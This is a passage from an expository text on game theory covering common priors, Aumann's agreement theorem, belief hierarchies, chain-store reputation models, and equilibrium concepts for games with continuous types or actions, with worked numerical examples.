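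When the prior is 0.8, the same neglect makes claims rarer. In the partly revealing equilibrium, player 2 must still believe that a claimant is Weak with probability 2/3. If $\chi$ is 1/2, the correct probability must be 8/15, because $\tfrac12 \times 0.8 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{8}{15} = \tfrac23$. The Weak type therefore claims with probability 2/7, compared with 1/2 when player 2 updates correctly. If $\chi$ is above 5/6, player 2 would fight even if only Strong players claimed, so neither type claims.

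## What if the type distribution is not commonly known?

In version B of the claim example, both types can always claim if the prior probability of Weak is one half, but not if it is 0.8. Player 1 therefore needs to know which probability player 2 starts from, player 2 needs to know what player 1 thinks it is, and so on. Assuming that the prior $q$ is common knowledge removes this regress, and players can then disagree during the game only because they have seen different things.

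### The debate about the common prior

Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to disagree*, proved that two people who start from the same prior but receive different private information must assign the same probability to an event if their updated probabilities for it are common knowledge between them.

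To prove this, let $x$ and $y$ be the two people's probabilities for an event $A$, and let $M$ be the smallest event that is common knowledge between them. Person 1 always knows whether $M$ has occurred, so $M$ divides into disjoint events, one for each piece of information person 1 could have received. Given any of these events, person 1 assigns $A$ probability $x$, because $x$ is common knowledge. Averaging over them gives $P(A \mid M) = x$. The same argument for person 2 gives $P(A \mid M) = y$. Since both people have the same prior $P$, $x = y$.

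People do disagree openly. Aumann conceded that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since some people respect each other's opinions and still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris, 1995) calls this perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors. Morris also asked why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when standard expected utility theory derives both separately for each decision maker. This question is especially hard to answer if choices alone cannot separate utilities from probabilities, as an earlier section showed.

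In 1987 Aumann argued that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of a Bayesian view of the world. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, replied that this does not follow on either of two readings of the model. On the first, a type only describes a player's current beliefs about the world and about other players' beliefs. The players then had no earlier stage at which they could have agreed on a prior, so the prior has no meaning. On the second, such a stage did exist, but Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian" and considers the common prior problematic even there. The first objection applies to Harsanyi's two firms but not to poker, where the opening lottery actually takes place.

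Hanson (2006) defends common priors by arguing that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

### A separate prior for each player

Some economists have claimed that anything can happen once players have different priors, but *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, a paper on such models, argues that this is wrong. In a game tree, most of the equilibrium conditions survive. To rewrite the game, we give each player $i$ a prior $q_i$ and use it to calculate that player's expected payoff:

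$$U_i(\sigma) = \sum_{t \in T} q_i(t) \sum_{z \in Z} \pi_\sigma(z \mid t)\, u_i(t, z).$$

| Condition | What happens when priors differ |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Nash equilibrium | Players choose best replies as before, each using their own prior. |
| Sequential rationality | It stays the same, because only the belief of the player who moves matters. |
| Bayes' rule on the path | Players use their own priors. If one player rules out a type that another considers possible, they may disagree about which information sets are on the path. |
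| Osborne and Rubinstein's shared belief about each player | It no longer makes sense. Battigalli's minimal definition, which gives every type its own beliefs, can replace it. |
| Merotto and Wolitzky's shared probability system | Each player needs a separate system, since the system includes the probabilities of types. |
| Consistency | All players can use the same trembles, but each applies Bayes' rule to their own prior. |

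In the claim example, player 1 knows her own type, so the only prior that affects her choice is the one she thinks player 2 has.

Suppose that in version B, player 2 has two possible types. The trusting type thinks player 1 is Weak with probability 0.5, and the suspicious type thinks so with probability 0.8. Only player 2 knows which type is the actual one. Both types of player 1 think player 2 is suspicious with probability 0.2. As in an earlier example, no common prior can produce these beliefs, because player 1's beliefs imply that the two players' types are independent and player 2's imply that they are correlated.

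In one equilibrium, both types of player 1 always claim. Player 2 therefore learns nothing from a claim, so a trusting player 2 gives way and a suspicious one fights. Player 1 expects a fight with probability 0.2, so a claim is worth 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the Strong type and 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the Weak type. If player 2's suspicion were common knowledge, the Weak type would claim at most half the time.

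### Beliefs about beliefs

The trusting and suspicious types of player 2 have the same payoffs and differ only in their beliefs about player 1. Two types can also agree about the facts and differ only in what they think someone else believes. This is the regress that Harsanyi wanted to avoid, but we can describe it one level at a time:

1. List the facts that matter for payoffs. In the claim example, player 1 is either Strong or Weak.
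2. A player's first-order belief is a probability distribution over these facts.
3. A second-order belief is a joint distribution over the facts and the other players' first-order beliefs. It has to be joint because the two may be correlated.
4. A third-order belief also covers the others' second-order beliefs, and so on. The infinite list is the player's belief hierarchy.
5. Keep only the hierarchies whose levels fit together. A player cannot give Weak a probability of 0.8 at the first level and a total of 0.5 at the second. Players must also be certain that the others' levels fit together, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on.

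The first three levels in the example look like this:

| Level | Weak player 1 | Suspicious player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Certain that player 1 is Weak | Thinks player 1 is Weak with probability 0.8 |
| Second | Thinks player 2's probability of Weak is ½ (with probability 0.8) or 0.8 (with probability 0.2) | Certain that player 1 knows her own strength |
| Third | Certain that player 2 thinks player 1 knows her own strength | Certain that player 1 considers suspicion unlikely, with probability 0.2 |

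Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that these hierarchies can serve as types. Each hierarchy corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the facts and the other players' hierarchies, so no further level of beliefs is needed. The set of all such hierarchies, called the universal type space, includes those from every ordinary model, with or without a common prior.

A common prior is hard to detect from beliefs at the lower levels. If players in a finite model have different priors but consider the same states possible, then for any number of levels, say 100, another finite model has a common prior and exactly the same beliefs at the first 100 levels. We therefore could not rule out a common prior by asking trusting and suspicious players what they think the others think, however many levels we asked about. This limit does not apply to Aumann's theorem, because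 the theorem assumes common knowledge, which involves every level.

### Equilibrium without a common prior

A finite game has an equilibrium even if the players' priors differ, but a game with infinitely many types may not have one. In work first posted in 2025, Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*, give a condition that guarantees existence. Let $\eta_i(E \mid t_i)$ be the probability that type $t_i$ assigns to an event $E$ about the other players' types and any facts that nobody knows. Beliefs are absolutely continuous if there is a reference distribution $\nu$, with all types and unknown facts independent, such that for every player, type and event,

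$$\nu_{-i}(E) = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \eta_i(E \mid t_i) = 0.$$

In other words, no type of any player may assign positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $\nu$. An equilibrium then exists if payoffs are continuous in actions and each player's action set is compact, as every finite set is. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, including a bound on payoffs for each of a player's own types.

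The proof exchanges probabilities for payoffs, as in an earlier section. It makes $\nu$ the common prior and multiplies each player's payoffs by the ratio of that player's actual belief to the reference probability. For the trusting and suspicious types, $\nu$ can give each of the four combinations probability 1/4.

| Player 1 and player 2 | Factor for player 1's payoffs | Factor for player 2's payoffs |
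|---|---|---|
| Strong, trusting | 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 |
| Weak, trusting | 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 |
| Strong, suspicious | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 |
| Weak, suspicious | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 |

If both types claim, a suspicious player 2 in the new game expects ½ × 0.4 × (−1) + ½ × 1.6 × 2 = 1.4 from fighting and 1 from giving way. The original beliefs yield the same two numbers.

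An equilibrium of the new game may include suboptimal choices by a set of types that has probability zero under $\nu$. Without a common prior, there is no agreed standard for ignoring such types, so Kojevnikov and Song require every type to choose optimally. They replace the suboptimal choices with best replies, which does not change any other player's expected payoff because the other players also assign those types probability zero.

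Absolute continuity always holds if there are countably many types. It can also hold with a continuum, for example when each player's type is a number and each player believes the other's type is normally distributed, but with different variances. It fails when two players see the same signal from a continuum, because each is certain of the signal the other saw, but no reference distribution can give positive probability to every possible signal.

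The theorem is about games in which each player chooses once. We can apply it to a finite base tree by treating each complete plan as a single action, but the equilibrium it guarantees may depend on empty threats.

### The chain store

Sequential play can depend heavily on a very small probability in $q$. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show this with a game that Selten called the chain-store paradox. A chain store has branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to enter the market, and if it enters, the store fights or gives way. Each rival sees everything that happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs below are a numerical example of their model.

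| What happens in a town | Rival's payoff | Ordinary store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the store gives way | ½ | 0 |
| The rival enters and the store fights | −½ | −1 |

If everyone knows that the store is ordinary, it gives way in the last town, where it has no later rivals to deter. Fighting in the second-to-last town would therefore achieve nothing, so the store gives way there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so all the rivals enter and the store earns nothing.

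Now suppose the store is tough with probability $p$, and a tough store prefers fighting to giving way. If the store fights with probability $F$, the rival's expected payoff from entering is $\tfrac12(1 - F) - \tfrac12 F = \tfrac12 - F$. In the last town only a tough store fights, so $F = p$ and the rival enters if $p < \tfrac12$.

With two towns left and $p$ below one half, an ordinary store must randomize between fighting and giving way. If it always fought, a fight would reveal nothing and the last rival would enter anyway. If it always gave way, a fight would prove that the store was tough, so an ordinary store would accept a loss of 1 to keep the last rival out. It therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises the probability of toughness to one half. The last rival is then indifferent and stays out half the time, which makes the store indifferent too. If $F$ is the total probability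 of a fight, Bayes' rule gives $p/F = \tfrac12$, so $F = 2p$, and the rival with two towns left enters only if $p$ is below one quarter.

Each additional town halves the threshold. With $n$ towns left, $F$ is $2^{n-1}p$, capped at 1, and the rival enters only if $p$ is below $1/2^n$. The next table assumes that $p$ is 0.1 and that nobody has entered yet.

| Towns left | Rival stays out if $p$ is above | Probability of a fight after entry | Rival's payoff from entering | Rival's choice |
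|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Enter |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Enter |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Enter |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.8 | −0.3 | Stay out |
| 5 or more | 1/32 or less | 1 | −0.5 | Stay out |

With 100 towns and a probability of toughness $p$ of 1/10, the first 97 rivals stay out, and an ordinary store expects to earn 194. If $p$ is only 1/1000, the first 91 rivals still stay out, because $1/2^{10} = 1/1024$ is less than 1/1000. Lowering $p$ from 1/10 to 1/1000 therefore affects six rivals, but lowering it further to zero brings in the other 91.

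The result also depends on what rivals believe after an unexpected move. Early in the game even an ordinary store would fight, so Bayes' rule does not determine what rivals should believe if the store gives way. Kreps and Wilson assume that rivals conclude the store is ordinary. There are other sequential equilibria, including one in which both kinds of store give way because fighting would make the last rival think the store is less likely to be tough. Kreps and Wilson exclude these by requiring that fighting never make a store seem less tough. Except at a few exact values of $p$, every remaining sequential equilibrium leads to the play described above.

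Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, get a similar result without a store that enjoys fighting. In their model, rivals suspect that the store may follow a rule of always fighting. Suppose a rival gets 1 from entering without a fight, 0 from entering with one and at least 0.75 from staying out. It then enters only if the probability of a fight is below one quarter, so each fight multiplies the probability that the store follows the rule by at least four. If that probability starts at 1/1000, four fights raise it above one quarter, and nobody else enters. A store that always fights therefore faces at most 4 entries, however many towns there are. The limit is 9 if the initial probability is one in a million and 14 if it is one in a billion.

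Reputation can even work when every player knows that fighting is costly for the store. In another example from Milgrom and Roberts, there are two rivals and three equally likely states:

- In state a, the store always fights.
- In states b and c, fighting costs it 0.2. It gets 1 if a rival stays out and 0 if it gives way.

The store cannot tell b from c. The first rival knows the state, while the second cannot tell a from b but recognises c. A rival gets 0.8 from staying out, 1 from entering without a fight and 0 from entering and facing a fight.

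Suppose the store would fight the first rival in both b and c. In state b, a fight leaves the second rival unsure whether the state is a or b, so entry is worth one half and this rival stays out. In state c, the second rival enters anyway. For the store, fighting is worth −0.2 + ½ × 1 = 0.3. If it gave way, the second rival would rule out state a and enter, leaving the store with 0. The store is therefore willing to fight, and the first rival stays out even in state c, where all three players know that fighting is costly but the store does not know that the second rival knows it.

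### Small changes at distant levels

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) proves that small changes in beliefs about beliefs can have this kind of effect in a very wide class of games. It illustrates the idea with a game based on Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, in which two players choose at the same time whether to attack. A player who does not attack gets 0. A player who attacks gets $\theta$ if the other also attacks and $\theta - 1$ otherwise. If it is common knowledge that $\theta$ is 2/5, there is an equilibrium in which both attack and another in which neither does.

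Now suppose $\theta$ is 2/5 or −2/5 with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. If it is 2/5, player 1's computer sends player 2 a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

If $\theta$ is −2/5, player 1 does not attack. A player 2 who has received no message assigns this case probability ½/(½ + ¼) = 2/3 and does not attack either. If player 1 has sent one message and received no reply, she knows that $\theta$ is 2/5 but assigns probability 2/3 to her message having been lost. Her expected payoff from attacking is therefore at most ⅔ × (−3/5) + ⅓ × 2/5 = −4/15. The same calculation applies after every longer exchange, so nobody attacks, even after 100 messages. By then, the players' beliefs match common knowledge that $\theta$ is 2/5 for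 about the first 100 levels.

If we replace −2/5 with 6/5, the same reasoning gives the opposite result. Player 1 attacks when $\theta$ is 6/5, because attacking is then best whatever player 2 does. After each longer exchange, the expected payoff from attacking is at least ⅔ × 2/5 + ⅓ × (−3/5) = 1/15, so everyone attacks.

The theorem concerns rationalizable actions, which survive repeated removal of actions that are not best replies to any belief about what remains. It assumes that each action is strictly best under some possible payoffs, whatever the other players do. For any type in a finite model and any of that type's rationalizable actions, there are other types with arbitrarily close beliefs at each level for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. If a stricter equilibrium concept excludes the action, it therefore predicts wrongly for some of these nearby types. An analyst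 who can check only finitely many levels of beliefs cannot rule those types out.

How worrying this is depends on which models count as nearby. In both versions of the message game, the prior probability that $\theta$ is 2/5 is only one half. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris also require the prior probabilities to be close. Under that requirement, a nearby model can select the equilibrium without an attack but not the one with an attack. The theorem is therefore most worrying when the prior is only a modelling device, because there is then no real lottery whose probabilities we could check.

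### What changes when moves come in sequence

The theorem does not apply directly to game trees, because two plans that differ only at an information set that play never reaches give the same payoff, so neither can be strictly better. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, extends it using interim sequential rationalizability. Under this concept, players choose optimally at every information set and start out certain that the others do too. After a surprise, they may form any belief that fits what they know. Penta shows that the predictions of this concept are the robust ones. In a sequential game, unlike a simultaneous one, the robust predictions depend on what players know about payoffs.

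Penta (2009), in *Higher Order Beliefs in Dynamic Environments*, explains this with the difference between knowing something and giving it probability one. In version A of the claim example, player 2 does better by giving way to either type. If player 2 knows this, player 2 gives way even after an unexpected claim, so both types claim. But if player 2 only gives it probability one, an unexpected claim may convince player 2 that fighting is better after all. The threat to fight is then credible, and player 1 may reasonably make no claim. In version B, even a player 2 who knows the payoffs may decide after an unexpected claim that player 1 is Weak, so the concept allows play both with and without claims.

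Long games can be even less predictable. Weinstein and Yildiz prove in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* that a slight change in players' beliefs can make any feasible and individually rational payoffs of an infinitely repeated game the only rationalizable ones.

An analyst can make sharper predictions by ruling out some payoffs. In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) drops the assumption that every strategy could be optimal under some payoffs. Strong belief in rationality, the form of forward induction described in the previous section, can then exclude some strategies and still be robust. Wang also studies signalling games in which the receiver might already know the sender's type, and uses the beer–quiche game to show that allowing for this possibility can make the robust prediction more precise.

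## What changes when types or actions form a continuum?

In Spence's education model, a worker can choose any amount of education instead of one of finitely many levels. Kreps and Wilson's definition does not strictly cover this case, because it derives beliefs from sequences of fully mixed strategies, which give every available move positive probability. No such strategy exists here, because the education levels are uncountable and a strategy can give positive probability to at most countably many moves. This limit holds because, for any whole number n, at most n moves can each have a probability of 1/n or more.

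With a continuum of types, Bayes' rule can fail to determine beliefs even on the equilibrium path. Suppose productivity is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and each type chooses a different level of education. Each level then has probability zero, so Bayes' rule always gives zero divided by zero. If Bayes' rule were the only restriction, the employer could believe that every worker has a productivity of 1.

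The standard replacement is a regular conditional probability. It assigns a belief $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ to each message $m$ so that, for every set $B$ of types and every set $S$ of messages that we can assign a probability,

$$P(t \in B,\ m \in S) = \int_S \mu(B \mid m)\, P(dm).$$

In the example, the employer must now recognise the worker's type at almost every level of education. However, changing the employer's belief at any one level would not affect the integral. This rarely matters in probability theory, but in a game a player might deliberately choose that level.

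Myerson and Reny (2020) give an example of the problems this can cause in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*. Chance draws two numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, independently and uniformly from −1 to 3. Player 1 sees $\theta_1$ and chooses $x$, which is 1 or −1. Player 2 sees only $x$ and chooses $y$, also 1 or −1. Player 1 gets $xy$ and player 2 gets $\theta_2 y$. Neither player learns anything about $\theta_2$, which is 1 on average, so player 2 should choose $y = 1$ and player 1 should choose $x = 1$.

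Suppose instead that player 1 chooses −1 unless $\theta_1$ is exactly −1, and player 2 always does the opposite of player 1. If player 1 chooses 1, player 2 infers that $\theta_1$ is −1. The distribution of $\theta_2$ given this single value is arbitrary, so player 2 may believe that $\theta_2$ is −1 too, which makes −1 the best reply. Player 1 then gets −1 whatever she does.

### Games without an equilibrium

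A finite game always has a sequential equilibrium, but a game with continuous actions may not, even if payoffs are continuous. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) describes a small example, a signalling game essentially due to Eric van Damme and Alejandro Manelli. Player 1's type $t$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. She sends a number $a$ between −1 and 1. Player 2 sees $a$ and chooses $b$, which is 1 or −1. Player 1 gets $-|t - b + a|$ and player 2 gets $ab$.

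Player 2's best reply is to match the sign of $a$, and both replies are equally good if $a$ is 0. If type 1 sends a small positive number, player 2 replies with 1 and type 1 gets $-a$. Type 1 can therefore get as close to 0 as she likes, so in equilibrium she must get exactly 0. This requires her to send 0 and player 2 to reply with 1. By the same reasoning, type −1 must also send 0, but she needs player 2 to reply with −1. Player 2 cannot tell the types apart when both send 0, and so cannot give each the reply she needs, which means that no equilibrium is sequentially rational.

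The players can still come very close. If the types send 0.01 and −0.01, each gets −0.01 and could gain at most 0.01 by changing her message. Player 2's reply continues to match the type as the messages shrink towards 0, but in the limit both types send 0, so player 2 can no longer infer the type from the message. Myerson and Reny call this "strategic entanglement".

Christopher Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson found a similar problem in 1995 in a two-stage game with observed moves, which has no subgame perfect equilibrium. According to *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information* (2020), they also showed that such equilibria exist if players can coordinate using a random draw that they all see at each stage. However, Myerson and Reny point out that this remedy can add equilibria that are not even approximate equilibria of the original game.

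A game with a continuum of types may not have even an approximate equilibrium. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, by Hellman and Levy, discusses a three-player game by Robert Simon that has no equilibrium in measurable strategies, the kind for which we can calculate expected payoffs. A later two-player game by Hellman has no approximate equilibrium in such strategies if the permitted error is small enough. In both games, players choose only once, from finitely many actions.

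One of Hellman and Levy's information structures shows how this can happen. Each state is linked to one state that player 1 cannot tell apart from it and to another that player 2 cannot. Following these links amounts to moving around a circle in steps of a fixed irrational length, so we never return to the starting point. The states therefore form uncountably many separate, infinite chains.

The game on any single chain has an equilibrium. An equilibrium of the whole game has to combine one from every chain, and the result may vary too erratically for expected payoffs to be defined. Hellman and Levy study games in which each type considers only finitely or countably many states possible. They prove that such a game has a measurable equilibrium, one regular enough for expected payoffs to be defined, if all common-knowledge events can be built from a countable list of events. Otherwise, some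 game with the same common-knowledge events has no measurable equilibrium.

In the same structure, players can have a common prior before they learn anything but none once we consider only their own chain. If each player considers their two possible states equally likely, a uniform distribution over all states is a common prior. But on a single chain, all states would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one.

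### Small errors and generalized sequences

Replacing the continuum with a fine grid to avoid these problems can go wrong, as Myerson and Reny's 2017 draft shows using George Akerlof's model of a market for goods of unknown quality. Quality $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows it. The good is worth $\theta$ to the seller and $1.5\theta$ to the buyer. The seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses.

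If the buyer accepted certain prices, every seller with a good worth less than the highest of these, $p$, would ask for $p$. The average quality of the goods offered at $p$ would be at most $p/2$, making them worth at most $0.75p$ on average to the buyer, so the buyer would do better to refuse. The probability of a sale is therefore zero in every Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose the seller can choose only from a finite list of pricing plans, each of which sets a price for every quality. One plan sets a price between $\theta$ and $1.5\theta$ for all but the lowest qualities, and no other plan uses these prices. The buyer can then infer the quality from the price and accepts. The finite game has a sequential equilibrium in which every good is sold, but only because no plan on the list sets the highest price for a bad good.

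The 2020 version therefore works directly with the infinite game and allows small errors in optimization. A strategy profile $\sigma$ is a conditional ε-equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every set $S$ of signals that player $i$ receives with positive probability,

$$U_i(\sigma'_i, \sigma_{-i} \mid S) \leq U_i(\sigma \mid S) + \varepsilon$$

for every strategy $\sigma'_i$ that differs from $\sigma_i$ only from that date onwards. In other words, player $i$ can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by changing plans after learning that the signal is in $S$.

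Myerson and Reny use nets, a generalization of sequences, to test behaviour off the path. For a whole number $n$ and a finite set $F$ of moves, each player follows $\sigma$ with probability $1 - 1/n$ and otherwise picks at random from the available moves in $F$. Then $n$ grows and $F$ takes in more and more moves. The moves never all have positive probability at the same time, but each move has positive probability once $F$ includes it.

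Trembles must apply to chance moves as well as to players' choices. Suppose player 1 can choose −1, which is always best for her, or any number from 0 to 1. If she chooses −1, player 2 sees a random number from 0 to 1. Otherwise, player 2 sees the number she chose. Player 2 wants to choose −1 if player 1 did, and 1 otherwise. If only player 1 trembles, any particular number, such as 0.37, can have positive probability only because she might have chosen it. Player 2 would therefore conclude from every number that player 1 had deviated, even though she never does in equilibrium. If chance can also give 0.37 a small positive probability, player 2 need not draw this conclusion.

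A profile is a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium if some net of such trembles converges to it and every profile in the net is a conditional ε-equilibrium of the game with chance's trembles. Myerson and Reny prove that one exists for every positive $\varepsilon$ in what they call regular projective games. In these games, the sets of moves are compact, payoffs are continuous, players see each component of an earlier move exactly or not at all, and chance's probabilities meet a continuity condition. This class includes many signalling games and games with observed actions. Every such equilibrium is also subgame perfect up to an error of $\varepsilon$, except in subgames that no strategies could reach with positive probability. In finite games, letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero gives exactly the sequential equilibria.

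In infinite games, this limit may exist only as a list of probabilities for outcomes, with no strategies that produce them. These probabilities can also fail to form an ordinary probability distribution. As the two messages in the signalling game shrink towards 0, the message is still positive half the time, so in the limit it is positive with probability one half. But for any fixed positive number, such as 0.001, the probability that the message is larger goes to zero. No countably additive distribution has both properties, so the limit is only finitely additive.

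Letting chance tremble also permits the odd equilibrium with $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, since chance might tremble to −1 for both numbers together. Myerson and Reny exclude it by requiring chance to tremble independently for each number and only to nearby values.

### When players see moves through noise

Greinecker and colleagues attribute these failures to information that changes abruptly when actions change slightly. In the signalling game, player 2 can distinguish 0.01 from −0.01 perfectly, however small we make the messages, but learns nothing when both are 0. Their definition applies to games where this cannot happen. The probability that a player's signal is in a set $E$ after history $h$ must have the form

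$$P(E \mid h) = \int_E g(h, s)\, d\mu(s),$$

where the fixed distribution $\mu$ does not depend on the history and the density $g$ varies continuously with past actions. They also require a bound on $g$, as well as bounded payoffs that are continuous in actions. If player 2 saw player 1's message plus a normally distributed error, the signalling game would meet these conditions and would have an equilibrium.

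The main step in the proof is to exchange probabilities for payoffs, as in an earlier section. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 gets a signal that is correct with probability 3/4. We can replace the signal with a fair coin toss if we multiply all payoffs by 3/2 when the toss matches player 1's move and by 1/2 when it does not. Expected payoffs stay the same, since ½ × 3/2 = 3/4 and ½ × ½ = 1/4. The signals no longer carry information, so players can no longer use small differences in them to coordinate, and standard fixed-point methods apply.

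Greinecker and colleagues test behaviour off the path only at sets of information sets that can be reached with positive probability and that include all sufficiently close past actions of the player. Strategies that give positive probability to every open interval of actions reach all these sets. A sequential equilibrium is a limit of strategies that reach all these sets and are nearly optimal at each.

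Without noise, a test of this kind would be too weak. In an example from Myerson and Reny, chance draws a number from 0 to 1, player 1 sees it and names a number, and player 2 sees both and names a third. Each player gets 1 if all three numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. If both players pick their numbers uniformly at random, they get 0. Yet these strategies pass a test based on open intervals, because player 1 matches chance's number with probability zero, so the test never checks how player 2 responds to a match.

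Greinecker and colleagues prove that every game in their class has an equilibrium, that every such equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and that in standard finite games their definition selects the same strategies as Kreps and Wilson's. Their equilibrium consists of actual strategies and ordinary probabilities, but it has no belief system in the limit, so we cannot judge it by whether its beliefs are plausible.

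They apply the definition to two firms that choose quantities in turn. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production is free. If the firms chose at the same time, each would produce 1/3 and earn 1/9. If the second firm saw the first firm's quantity exactly, the first would produce 1/2 and earn 1/8, and the second would produce 1/4. Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that the first firm's advantage is fragile, because in his model, with any noise in what the second firm sees, both firms produce 1/3 in every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Giovanni Maggi found the same result with continuous quantities.

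In such an equilibrium, the second firm might produce 1/3 even after a signal near 1/2. But if the noise can only shift the signal slightly, the first firm must have produced close to 1/2, and the second firm's best reply is about 1/4. Greinecker and colleagues' definition of sequential equilibrium requires this reply. The first firm can therefore earn close to 1/8 by producing 1/2, so it must earn at least about that much in every sequential equilibrium. Since it earns only 1/9 in pure-strategy equilibria, every sequential equilibrium must involve randomization when the noise is small.

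### Definitions that keep beliefs

Other authors avoid trembles and state directly what players must believe. For games with observed actions, *Perfect Regular Equilibrium* (Jung, 2010) replaces Bayes' rule with regular conditional probabilities from one period to the next. The resulting equilibria are always subgame perfect, and their beliefs are correct on the equilibrium path. A simple extension of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that relies on Bayes' rule can lack both properties when there is a continuum of types and actions.

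Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* extends plain consistency, a condition that requires players to update their beliefs about independent parts of the strategy profile separately, to infinite games. This is especially useful when a player chooses an experiment, or a set of rules for others, from a continuum, as in the earlier information-design example. Watson also uses the condition to justify beliefs that Myerson assumed in a 1983 model of a designer with private information.

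Neither definition guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Both require exact optimality, which is impossible in the signalling game with two types.

| Kind of game | Suitable definition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Players see continuous moves exactly, such as prices or education | Myerson and Reny's | Strategies are only approximately optimal, and the limit may not correspond to any strategies |
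| Players see continuous moves with noise | Greinecker and colleagues' | It gives no beliefs in the limit |
| A sender or designer has a continuum of options | Watson's plain consistency | An equilibrium may not exist |
| Players see all moves, and the analyst already has a candidate equilibrium to check | Jung's | An equilibrium may not exist, and beliefs after surprises remain flexible |

Auctions often fall outside both classes with existence theorems, because payoffs can jump when a slightly higher bid turns a loss into a win. *Perfect equilibria in games of incomplete information* (2021) gives existence results that allow such jumps when bidders act simultaneously, with all-pay auctions as an example. These results concern a refinement of Bayesian Nash equilibrium, not perfect Bayesian equilibrium for game trees.

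### A stopping game with its own definition

Authors still write new definitions when their game fits none of the existing ones. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight* (De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski, 2026) studies two players who watch a number $X$ move randomly and continuously between 0 and 1, with no tendency to rise or fall. Either player can stop the game at any moment, and it ends automatically if $X$ reaches 0 or 1. Player 1 then pays player 2 an amount that increases with $X$. At any given $X$, player 1 pays more if she stops first than if player 2 does, so both would rather let the other stop. Player 1 knows from the start whether $X$ will end at 0 or at 1, but player 2 does not.

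De Angelis and colleagues found no definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium in the literature that applied to this game, so they wrote one with four parts. They calculate player 2's belief at each moment and identify a set of pairs of $X$ and this belief from which play may start. They then require each strategy to depend on the past only through these two quantities and to be optimal from every starting point in the set. They do not need to specify beliefs after an unexpected action, because the only deviation player 2 could observe is stopping, which ends the game.

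In the equilibrium they find, player 1 never stops if she knows that $X$ will end at 0. If she knows that it will end at 1, she sometimes stops when $X$ reaches a new maximum. Let $\Gamma$ be the probability that this second type has not yet stopped. As long as the game continues, player 2 believes that $X$ will end at 1 with probability

$$p = \frac{X\,\Gamma}{1 - X + X\,\Gamma}.$$

If player 1 never stopped, $\Gamma$ would be 1 and the belief would be $X$. If $X$ is 0.6 and $\Gamma$ is one half, the belief falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. So by risking an early stop, player 1 makes player 2 more pessimistic whenever player 1 does not stop. Player 2 is then more willing to stop, which is what player 1 wants.

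Player 2 stops when $X$ has fallen far enough below its maximum. Suppose player 1 pays $X$ if she stops first or the game runs to its end, and three quarters of $X$ if player 2 stops first. Under De Angelis and colleagues' formula, player 2 then stops when $X$ falls to two thirds of its maximum, provided the maximum is high enough. In equilibrium, this maximum may have to start above the initial value of $X$. If neither player could foresee the end, player 2 could wait and expect to receive the starting value of $X$. Player 1's foresight makes the expected payment strictly lower.

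## How are these equilibria computed?

Pen and paper are enough for a small signalling game. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Guess which moves each type makes. The types may pool, separate or randomise.
2. Use Bayes' rule to find the receiver's belief at every information set that the guess reaches, and then the receiver's best reply.
3. Check whether any type would gain by switching to another move. If so, discard the guess.
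4. At the remaining information sets, look for beliefs under which the receiver's reply deters every deviation.

We can try this on version B of the claim example. The prior is one half, and after a claim player 2 hears the earlier scout's report, which is right with probability three quarters. Player 2 is still willing to fight only if the probability of Weak is at least two thirds.

| Guess | Player 2's reply | Does the guess survive? |
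|---|---|---|
| Both types claim | Belief in Weak is 3/4 after the report "Weak" and 1/4 after "Strong", so player 2 fights only after "Weak" | No, the Weak type expects −5/4 from claiming |
| Only Strong claims | Give way | No, the Weak type would claim too |
| Only Weak claims | Fight | No, the Weak type gets −2 |
| Neither type claims | Depends on beliefs off the path | Possibly |

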